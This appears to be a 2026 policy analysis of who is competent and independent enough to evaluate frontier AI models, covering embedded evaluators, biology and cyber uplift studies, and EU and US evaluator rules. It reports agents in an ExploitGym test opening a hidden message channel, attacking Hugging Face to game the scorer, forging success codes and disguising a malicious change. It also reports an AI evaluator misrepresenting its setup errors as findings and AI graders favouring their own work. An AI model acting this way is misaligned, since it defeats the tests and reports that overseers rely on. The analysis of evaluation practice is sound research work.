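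The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent evaluation. One of its critics, Bak-Coleman (2026), gives examples of overlap between organisations in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and has also worked at a Georgetown University research centre and a philanthropic fund. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. These two careers illustrate the overlap but don't show how common such moves are.

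The worry about shared assumptions applies even if everyone is honest. Suppose company staff and outside evaluators all assume that the most likely biological attacker is a beginner. Both would test whether a model helps beginners, and neither would notice if it helped trained biologists much more.

Suppose that a company's team misses 20% of dangerous capabilities, and an outside evaluator also misses 20%.

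- If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 4% of the capabilities (0.2 × 0.2). The outsider catches 80% of what the company missed.
- Suppose instead that a shared assumption makes both miss the same 10%, and that each misses about 11% of the rest for unrelated reasons. Each still misses 20% overall, but now both miss about 11% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11²). The outsider catches only about 44% of what the company missed.

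The evaluator is equally skilled in both cases, so a test of individual skill would not reveal the difference. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists a greater diversity of perspectives and expertise among the possible benefits of outside assessment. A company gets little of this benefit from outsiders who think like its own staff.

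The obvious defence of the overlap is that hardly anyone outside the companies has had a chance to learn the work. Internal teams know their systems far better than outsiders, who have sometimes had less than a week with a model. A rule against hiring former company staff would exclude many of the people who have watched a frontier model being trained or seen how its safeguards work.

Experience inside an AI company is very useful for judging a company's monitoring or its training process. It helps less with elicitation, which people can practise on public models. For threat modelling, a biologist or a police investigator may well know more about attackers than anyone at an AI company. Shared assumptions are also most dangerous in threat modelling, because evaluators get so little feedback that could correct them. An organisation could reasonably hire former company staff to examine safeguards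 and look elsewhere for people to describe the threats.

A former employee of the company brings knowledge and perhaps old loyalties, while an evaluator who hopes to be hired there has a reason to please the company but no added knowledge. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that their employment check misses pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting. The omission of pending offers looks the least defensible, because the field could correct it without losing any experience.

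Bak-Coleman adds that the conditions can't address evaluators' fear of not being invited back. That fear would also affect people with no ties to the industry, as long as companies decide who gets access.

None of this shows that evaluators have gone easy on companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the three METR reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, provides some evidence that they haven't. The reviewers tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say that its feedback did not change their conclusions. Still, one critical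 review can't rule out a blind spot that METR and Anthropic share, because neither would have thought to mention it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe the plan as giving evaluators employee-like privileges inside the companies, with access to models before deployment. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

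The three METR reviewers had agreed on their terms before this and worked only from Anthropic's written risk report. Embedded evaluators are supposed to see much more. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

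Anthropic started by giving a METR team this kind of access, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The update also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentioned early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

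Solaiman's point matters because access doesn't make anyone competent, though it does give people something to learn from. An embedded evaluator can predict how a model will behave after further training and then see what happens, or ask the engineers why a test failed. This is close to an apprenticeship, except that the evaluators are supposed to check up on the people they learn from. Embedding evaluators could reduce the field's reliance on former company staff, since people could gain inside experience without working for the company. But it could also make the entanglement worse if evaluators who share an office with the staff for years come to think as they do.

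The arrangement spreads what evaluators learn only if they can tell other people. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

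METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, which is much better than leaving readers to guess. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it all together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the parts that were hardest to judge. Other evaluators can't learn much from the case, so the experience mostly stays with the people who had access.

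### Accenture's role

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate and red-team its models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation.

Together the two investments come to at least $400 million a year, which is a lot for such a young occupation. If only a tenth went on salaries, and each evaluator cost $400,000 a year, that would pay for 100 people. There may not be 100 experienced evaluators looking for work, so Accenture might have to hire some away from other organisations, retrain its own staff or train newcomers. Hiring from other organisations would give Anthropic more evaluators without increasing the number in the field.

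Anthropic's case for Accenture is that it helps businesses and governments in many industries use AI and will bring this perspective to the tests. That experience should help with questions such as how safeguards hold up in ordinary use, but its value is less obvious for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Faculty's specialists may well have skills closer to the critical tasks, so the fit depends on whom Accenture assigns and what training they get.

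Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's evaluations, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Groves and colleagues call an assessor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it assesses, and "third-party" if it has none. By this definition Accenture is a second-party evaluator, although Anthropic describes the work as independent.

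Under Anthropic's October criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees may hardly affect it, but its staff write software with Claude Code, so it does rely on Anthropic to some extent. It also has an interest in its clients trusting AI products. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better and that it is paying Accenture itself because neither exists yet. It also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report what they find.

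## How well biologists, security testers and AI systems perform as evaluators

If experienced evaluators are scarce, the obvious substitutes are biologists, security testers and AI models. Each can do some of the steps in an evaluation, and the table gives a rough judgement of which steps.

| Step | Biologists | Security testers | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Know which laboratory steps are hard for them, less so for novices | Know how attackers get into networks | Can suggest scenarios, but somebody has to check them |
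| Task design | Good for laboratory tasks, after a pilot | Good for simulated networks | Better at ideas than at workable experiments |
| Elicitation | Little relevant practice | Some relevant practice | Can try many settings, but may miss their own setup errors |
| Grading | Good when there is a physical result to check | Good at spotting ways to cheat | Fast, but biased towards their own work |
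| Risk inference | Weak | Weak beyond the systems tested | Weak |
| Reporting | Know which biological details are dangerous | Used to disclosing flaws carefully | Write a lot and bury the main findings |
| Containment | Know laboratory safety | The strongest of the three | Can watch many runs, but need watching too |

### What biologists add when models outscore them

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, consists of questions about practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. eWeek, a technology news site, reported that the test had 322 questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, gives the number as 279, of which 172 require images.

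Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. Virologists answered questions in their own specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They scored 22.2% on average (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them (METR, 2026).

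The scoring is harsh, so an expert can score 22% while judging most statements correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get a five-statement question completely right only 22% of the time (0.74^5).

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether novices could use the models' knowledge. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, while novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3% and experts 31%. In molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with AI, by 32.5% to 25.3%, but the best model working alone scored 49.2%.

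These written-test results come from only ten novices, who alternated between working with and without AI. Some of the study's participants had experience evaluating language models, so they may have used the models better than most people would. But models working alone often beat novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices were still not getting the models' best performance.

Laboratory trials have found much smaller effects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial with 153 participants that CSIS discussed. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The people who assessed the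 samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The AI group got somewhat further through most of the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because novices learn some laboratory skills more easily by watching someone do them.

Biologists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, had expected AI to more than double the success rate, with 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group finishing. Both figures were too high. But novices did better than expected at growing cells, a task that supposedly depends on tacit knowledge. So knowing how to do laboratory work did not make people good at predicting how novices would perform.

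The next inference, from laboratory skill to an outbreak, is even harder to check. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers. This may be progress, but forecasters can also converge on a wrong estimate.

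Interpreting the trial takes statistical skill as well as knowledge of biology. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval ranged from AI users being about a quarter as likely to finish as participants without AI to being 2.6 times as likely. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but its results were also compatible with no effect.

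Most earlier laboratory trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, which found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that recruited employees who had never done this kind of work. It records how they used the AI and which parts of the experiment they completed.

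If models already outscore biologists on written questions, it might seem that evaluators no longer need biologists. But somebody has to write the answer key, and errors in the key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is right for 95% of questions. When a model that is right 60% of the time disagrees with the key, the key is at fault in only about 7% of cases. When the model is also right 95% of the time, the key is at fault in half of them. (This assumes that their errors are unrelated and ignores questions on which both are wrong.)

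If a model is often right when it disagrees with the answer key, an evaluator who always sides with the key will greatly understate what the model can do. A biologist can settle some of these disagreements by finding a published result or running an experiment. A biologist who only offers an opinion is less useful, since the model's answer may be better.

### What carries over from security testing

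Security testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Their knowledge of how attackers combine small weaknesses helps them model threats and build simulated networks. They also know how to isolate hostile software, which helps with containment.

Measuring how often a model succeeds is a bigger problem. A flaw in ordinary software often works every time under the same conditions, so one demonstration is enough. A language model can respond differently each time to the same prompt. One success still proves that the model can do something, but it gives little information about how often it will.

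Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in three of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Failures are even easier to misread. Ten in a row are poor evidence that a model can't complete an attack, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all ten (0.98^10). An attacker who makes 100 attempts with that model has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

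Fixes to AI models are also harder to check than fixes to ordinary software. After a developer repairs a software flaw, a tester can repeat the attack to see whether it still works. If a company trains a model to refuse a dangerous request, a reworded version may still succeed, so repeating the original request gives only weak evidence that the fix worked.

Elicitation also requires a different attitude. A security tester tries to get past a system's defences, whereas an evaluator often has to help the model by giving it suitable tools and a large enough token budget. Experienced testers may not notice which of their habits don't work for elicitation.

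In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack software through a specified weakness. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

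ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible. They were included because it is hard to tell whether a given weakness can be exploited. If 35% are impossible, a perfect and honest model would score only 65%. The impossible tasks also gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the codes that were supposed to prove success. They kept looking for other ways to cheat because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. METR believes OpenAI had not implemented that check.

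A security tester who attacked the scorer and the package store before the test might have found both problems. But somebody also had to realise that once agents share what they learn through messages, their attempts are no longer independent, so confidence intervals like the one above no longer apply. A security tester might not realise this even after finding the hidden channel, which a statistician might never find.

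### Whether many ordinary evaluators can replace a few rare ones

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that good questions for the most capable models have to come from people who know a field deeply, understand how AI fails and can design tests. People with all three skills may be very hard to find. The paper calls them the "evaluative 1%" and says that ten thousand less expert evaluators can't do the work of one hundred highly expert ones.

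Their argument starts with a model of a benchmark score:

score = true ability + bias + noise ÷ validity

Questions that leak into a model's training data lose value because they inflate its scores, which is one form of bias. Validity depends on how well the questions distinguish between the best models. A question is most useful when its difficulty is close to those models' ability.

In an invented example, a test has five questions at level 1, three at level 2 and two at level 3. A question contributes 1 to validity if its difficulty matches the best models' ability, 0.5 if one level away, and nothing if further away.

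- When the best models are at level 1, validity is 6.5 (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5).
- When they reach level 3, it is 3.5 (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1).
- When they reach level 4, it is 1 (2 × 0.5).

The test is now 6.5 times as noisy as it was at the start, and adding a thousand more level 1 questions would not help. This part of the argument is convincing. On one of the biology tests in *Beam Model Technical Report*, the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other, so the test could hardly rank them.

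However, Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that good evaluators are scarce. They derive that replacing questions gets more expensive as AI improves from the assumption that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, but the derivation can't show that this assumption is true.

Their evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that hires professionals to help train and evaluate AI. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, micro1 paid them 15 to 25% more per hour than their main jobs did. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience.

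This suggests that people who can do hard tasks are in short supply at the usual wage. It doesn't show how many of them there are, or whether they can design tests. The data come from one platform and include no comparison between questions from a few experts and questions from many weaker evaluators. The 1% figure is a label from an earlier theoretical paper, not a measurement.

The shortage may be less severe than Esposito and Zhang suggest, because a team can combine skills that few individuals have. Suppose each of the three skills occurs in one person in ten, independently of the others. Among 1,000 people, only about one would have all three, but about 100 would have each skill, enough for dozens of teams of three. Team members would still need to understand one another well enough to notice when a sensible biology question makes a bad test of a model.

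The second reason is that weaker evaluators may sometimes write a good question. If 10,000 of them write one question each and only 1% of the questions are hard enough, they will still produce 100 hard questions. To find them, an organisation could run the best models on all 10,000 and keep the questions the models get wrong. But if 5% of the answer keys contain errors, about 500 easy questions will also look hard, and only about one in six of the questions it keeps will be good.

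An expert would then have to check roughly 600 questions instead of writing 100. Whether this saves time depends on how long each check takes. The weaker evaluators can reduce how much experts write, but they can't remove the need for experts.

### AI models as researchers and graders

AI models are the cheapest way to add evaluators. Epoch AI, which researches progress in AI, has tested them on its own work, some of which resembles evaluation. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports results from November, which Epoch's staff graded by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. None of the six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so Epoch could easily have picked the worse assistant if it had relied on benchmark scores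 alone.

The models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, which is a worrying fault in a grader. When AISI checks a grading model against human experts, it should include answers that the model wrote itself, because otherwise the bias might not show up.

An earlier round, published in October, covered 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budgets so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which is a serious mistake for an evaluator. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the failures came from a flaw in the setup.

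The leading models scored 65% in that round, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier requirements and failed the most important ones, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job.

AI can still save skilled people a lot of time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. But anyone can check how fast a program runs, and the saving would probably be smaller on a task whose results took hours to check.

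### Investigating a model with the same model

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a much harder test of AI assistance. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent, and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

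Three people could not have read all the transcripts. If the average transcript had 3 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly a century of full-time work to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the attacking agents ran it, and most of the others ran an unreleased research model. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item, says the analysis used a model from the same family as one in the attack. METR's report is more specific and names GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles.

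Some of the problems came from ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

A subtler danger is that AI evaluators can share the attitudes of the agents they evaluate. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh because other agents had approved the change. A person reading the transcript would probably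 have seen the problem immediately.

The analysis agents might also have lied to protect the others. The investigators saw no sign of this, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

Using a model from a different company would reduce these risks, though that model might share some of the same faults. OpenAI might also have refused to let a competitor's model read its unredacted transcripts. The investigators already depended on OpenAI to raise their usage limits and switch off safeguards that had blocked some of the analysis.

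Some partial remedies don't need another company's model. The investigators chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that had sent it. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They could also have planted transcripts with known misconduct and counted how many the analysis agents missed. Such a blind proficiency test for the AI would work best if the planted cases included deception as well as obvious hacking.

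METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' mistakes, but it also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the agents. Both claims seem right. The agents made it possible to search the evidence, but the investigators still had to decide which findings to believe.

### Whether automation removes the work that trains evaluators

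Reading transcripts and making simple charts are both natural jobs for a beginner. Reading transcripts teaches them what normal runs look like and how models fail. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

If organisations stop hiring beginners for such jobs, they may run short of experienced people later. In the earlier example with good retention, the profession grew by a factor of 1.8 per cycle. If AI did most of the routine work and each mentor trained only 0.3 apprentices instead of two, the factor would be 0.95 (1 − 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5), and the profession would shrink by 5% per cycle.

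This is a prediction, and automation could also help beginners learn. Someone who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day can try more ideas and see results sooner, and that kind of feedback builds skill in elicitation. Experienced evaluators might have more time to teach.

Beginners would learn little by approving whatever an AI agent wrote. They could instead study part of a run and write down what happened before seeing the agent's summary. A supervisor can then go through the differences between the two accounts with them, and the team also learns how often the agent is wrong.

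That would be difficult with transcripts like those from the Hugging Face attack. At the same reading speed, a transcript of 3 million tokens takes about 150 hours, and the investigators found short passages hard to understand without the context. Beginners would do better with short evaluations, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, where they can follow a whole run. Puzzles that are now too easy to reveal much about the best models could still be used to train people.

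## How laws and codes define a qualified evaluator

Legislators have begun setting rules about who may evaluate AI models, although nobody yet has a well-tested way to tell good evaluators from bad ones. The EU's rules are the most specific about what education or experience an evaluator should have. American laws mostly leave these qualifications to a government agency or the AI companies.

### What the EU's code asks for

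The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote under chairs including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

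Companies that sign agree that their evaluation teams will combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. Appendix 3.4 gives three alternative signs that someone has one or the other:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, if relevant to the risk
- having developed a published method of evaluating models for that risk, which must be peer-reviewed or widely used
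- three years' work in a field directly relevant to the risk

If the field is "nascent", people can replace the three years with equivalent experience, either from studying in the field or from working in another field that gives them "directly transferable knowledge".

This clause is a legal form of adjacent-field substitution. The Code probably needs it, since few people had three years' experience of dangerous-capability evaluation in July 2025. But the glossary doesn't define "nascent", and the company is the first to decide whether knowledge transfers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, might disagree later. In 1990, a similar clause for keyhole surgery would have admitted almost any experienced gallbladder surgeon, even though these surgeons relied on touch, which did not transfer.

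The Code also requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to match what people trying to misuse the model could achieve. A team that couldn't get a model to perform well would therefore break the Code, whatever its members' qualifications. This is a better requirement than a doctorate, but it is much harder to check, because only another skilled evaluator can tell whether a team's elicitation was good.

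Appendix 3.5 has a separate test for outside evaluators. They must have significant expertise in the risk, along with technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them. Their finances, operations and management must be independent of the company.

This test is stricter in one way than the rule for a company's own staff, because an outside evaluator needs both kinds of expertise, while an employee can contribute just one to a team. It includes no criteria for degrees or years of experience, and no allowance for nascent fields. The Code also lets a company rely on the outside evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff instead of checking.

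Evaluators inside and outside the company are supposed to get adequate time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even a very good evaluator would probably miss things in that time, so the rule about time may improve evaluations more than the rules about qualifications.

### When a company finds nobody qualified

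Companies that sign the Code must normally have outsiders evaluate a model as well as testing it themselves. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. They are also exempt if they can't find a qualified evaluator, which works like this:

1. The company starts looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days.
2. It promptly notifies any evaluators it identifies.
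3. If it still fails to appoint a qualified one, it can go ahead with only its own evaluation.
4. When it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

Some exemption of this kind is reasonable in a field with so few evaluators. Without one, a company could be unable to release a harmless model because every outside team was busy. But the exemption also gives companies an incentive to reject applicants, because the company that wants to release the model also judges whether they are qualified. A company that interprets "significant domain expertise" very strictly will reject more applicants and is more likely to end up exempt.

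Suppose ten organisations answer a company's call for evaluators. If each has a 30% chance of meeting a relaxed standard, the chance that none of them qualifies is about 3% (0.7^10). If the standard is so strict that each has a 5% chance, the chance that none qualifies rises to about 60% (0.95^10). So a demanding definition of competence can reduce outside testing.

The fourth step is also vague. In the earlier example of unrelated mistakes, a company's team missed 20% of dangerous capabilities, and adding an outside evaluator reduced this to 4%. A company that found no evaluator would have to be much more suspicious of its own reassuring results. The Code doesn't specify how much more, and a company under pressure to release a model may decide to be only slightly more suspicious.

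### Whether to ask for credentials at all

The qualifications drew objections while the experts were drafting the Code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, recommends removing detailed credentials for companies' evaluation teams. It argues that requirements such as a PhD favour one type of person without evidence that such people evaluate better. It also says that large companies spread the work across teams, so researchers may design an evaluation that security engineers then run.

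Both objections seem right. Years of training predicted performance poorly in the study of surgeons and video games, and nobody has shown that a doctorate predicts skill at elicitation. The final Code partly avoids the problem because its qualifications are "indicative" and the PhD is one option among several.

The paper's remedy is less convincing. It would make the criteria optional until "verifiable standards" exist. It would only encourage outside assessment before release, and only if the model posed additional risks, the company lacked enough expertise of its own and qualified assessors were available. A company with a strong internal team would therefore never be encouraged to bring in outsiders, even though outsiders are useful partly because they make different mistakes from the company's staff, however good the staff are.

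Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued instead for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search for evaluators. The final Code suggests a call of about that length. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators for their competence, independence and integrity. Their main economic argument was that independent tests would make it less risky for startups and other small businesses to build products on these models, which would help AI spread through the European economy. They also thought a firm requirement would give new evaluators enough certainty to enter the market. They pointed out that the EU already requires yearly outside scrutiny of the largest online platforms, even though that assessment market was also young.

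Accreditation would make it less of a problem that companies judge applicants themselves, because a company could hardly claim that an accredited evaluator was unqualified. It would also save each company from repeating the same checks on security and conflicts of interest, which an accreditor can do fairly easily by reading policies, contracts and accounts.

Competence is harder to establish. The bite-mark examiners' board was also accredited, but that was no evidence that its members could identify who had bitten someone. Similarly, the platform comparison shows that the EU is willing to require assessments before a market matures, but not that the early assessors were competent. An accreditation scheme for AI evaluators would be much more useful if it recorded how often each organisation had missed capabilities that others later found.

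### Two candidates

Suppose two people apply to test whether a company's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. One is a virologist with a doctorate who has never tested a model. The other is a self-taught elicitation specialist who has spent two years getting models to perform difficult tasks but has no training in biology.

| Rule in the EU Code | Virologist | Elicitation specialist |
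|---|---|---|
| PhD, publications or equivalent experience | Meets it | Might meet it, if two years of engineering counts as equivalent |
| Published evaluation method | Doesn't meet it | Meets it only if they have published a suitable method |
| Three years in a relevant field | Meets it after three years' work in virology | A year short, but earlier study or transferable work might fill the gap |
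| Sole outside evaluator | Fails, with no experience of evaluating models | Fails, with no expertise in biology |

The virologist is the safer choice for a company that wants to avoid arguments with the AI Office, because the specialist has to rely on the word "equivalent" or the clause for nascent fields. A specialist who is self-taught might argue that a year of self-study counts as "studying in the field", since the Code doesn't require university study, but a cautious lawyer might not want to depend on this.

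If the company could hire only one of them, the virologist might well be the worse choice. They would know which laboratory steps matter, but if the model failed, they probably couldn't tell whether it lacked the ability or needed a better setup. The specialist could find out what the model can do, though they might not recognise a dangerous answer. The company could quickly check the specialist's skill by giving several candidates the same public model and seeing who gets it to perform best, but the Code doesn't require anything like this.

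The company should hire both, and the Code's approach works well here because it requires the team as a whole to combine technical and domain knowledge, so the two could qualify together. They could presumably also set up a firm and meet the test for outside evaluators, because the Code counts a company as an evaluator. The firm would need proper information security, which may be a bigger obstacle for two people than either one's lack of knowledge.

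The result also depends on the risk. If the company were testing for cyberattacks, the virologist's doctorate would be irrelevant. A specialist who had spent the two years getting models to break into simulated networks might meet both halves of the outside test alone.

### The AI Office's workshop and its network

On 12 June 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop, provisionally set for 15 July (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). They would help work out what independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have to show when companies hire them under the Code. The workshop was not meant to cover the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act, or the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model. The EU may therefore end up with different definitions of a qualified evaluator for different roles.

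Applicants had until 21 June. The AI Office planned to choose people with experience of high-quality evaluations, such as red-teaming or uplift studies, or with a record of "thought leadership" on evaluating systemic risks, such as prominent white papers. The second criterion could admit people who have never tested a model. They don't need that experience to address questions about independence, but it is riskier to have them decide what an elicitation expert needs to know.

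To apply, members of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators only had to state their membership and show a focus on the workshop's topic. They had joined the network by consenting when they took part in workshops on 13 December 2024 or 28 April 2025.

This looks a little like grandfathering, because the AI Office asked less of early participants than of newcomers. Like West Virginia's legislature in 1882, it used dates that had already passed, so nobody could join the network just to get the easier application. Attending a workshop is even weaker evidence of skill than ten years of practising medicine. However, network members got only an easier way to apply for a discussion, not a credential or permission to evaluate anything.

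The Code's criterion of three years' experience treats time in a job as a sign of skill, as grandfather clauses do, but it isn't quite grandfathering because newcomers can qualify the same way later. It would be much closer to grandfathering if the AI Office now wrote strict requirements and exempted members of the network.

Early practitioners can influence how a good practitioner is defined, as Frank Broaker could in New York accountancy. If most people at a workshop have doctorates, they may in good faith overestimate how much a doctorate matters. The AI Office could check a draft rule by listing people who have found model abilities that other teams missed and counting how many the rule would exclude.

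### What American laws require

By September 2026, three American states had passed laws that affect who audits or verifies AI systems. Congress is considering a bill, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft.

| Text | Who judges competence | What competence means | Whether developers must use an evaluator, and from when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Government Operations Agency | Expertise in assessing AI risks, and staff with enough technical expertise | No. The agency must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
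| California AB 1405 (law) | The auditor, with the same agency handling complaints | The audit team collectively has the skills it needs | No, but auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | Department of Consumer Protection | Expert leadership and state approval | No. It sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | The developer that hires the auditor | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts | Yes, every year from 1 January 2028 |
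| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Department of Commerce | Mostly left to regulations | Yes for very large developers, every six months, if it becomes law |
| Anthropic's draft | No licensing authority | No licence needed | It has no legal force |

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

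The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. No agency approves auditors in advance. The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

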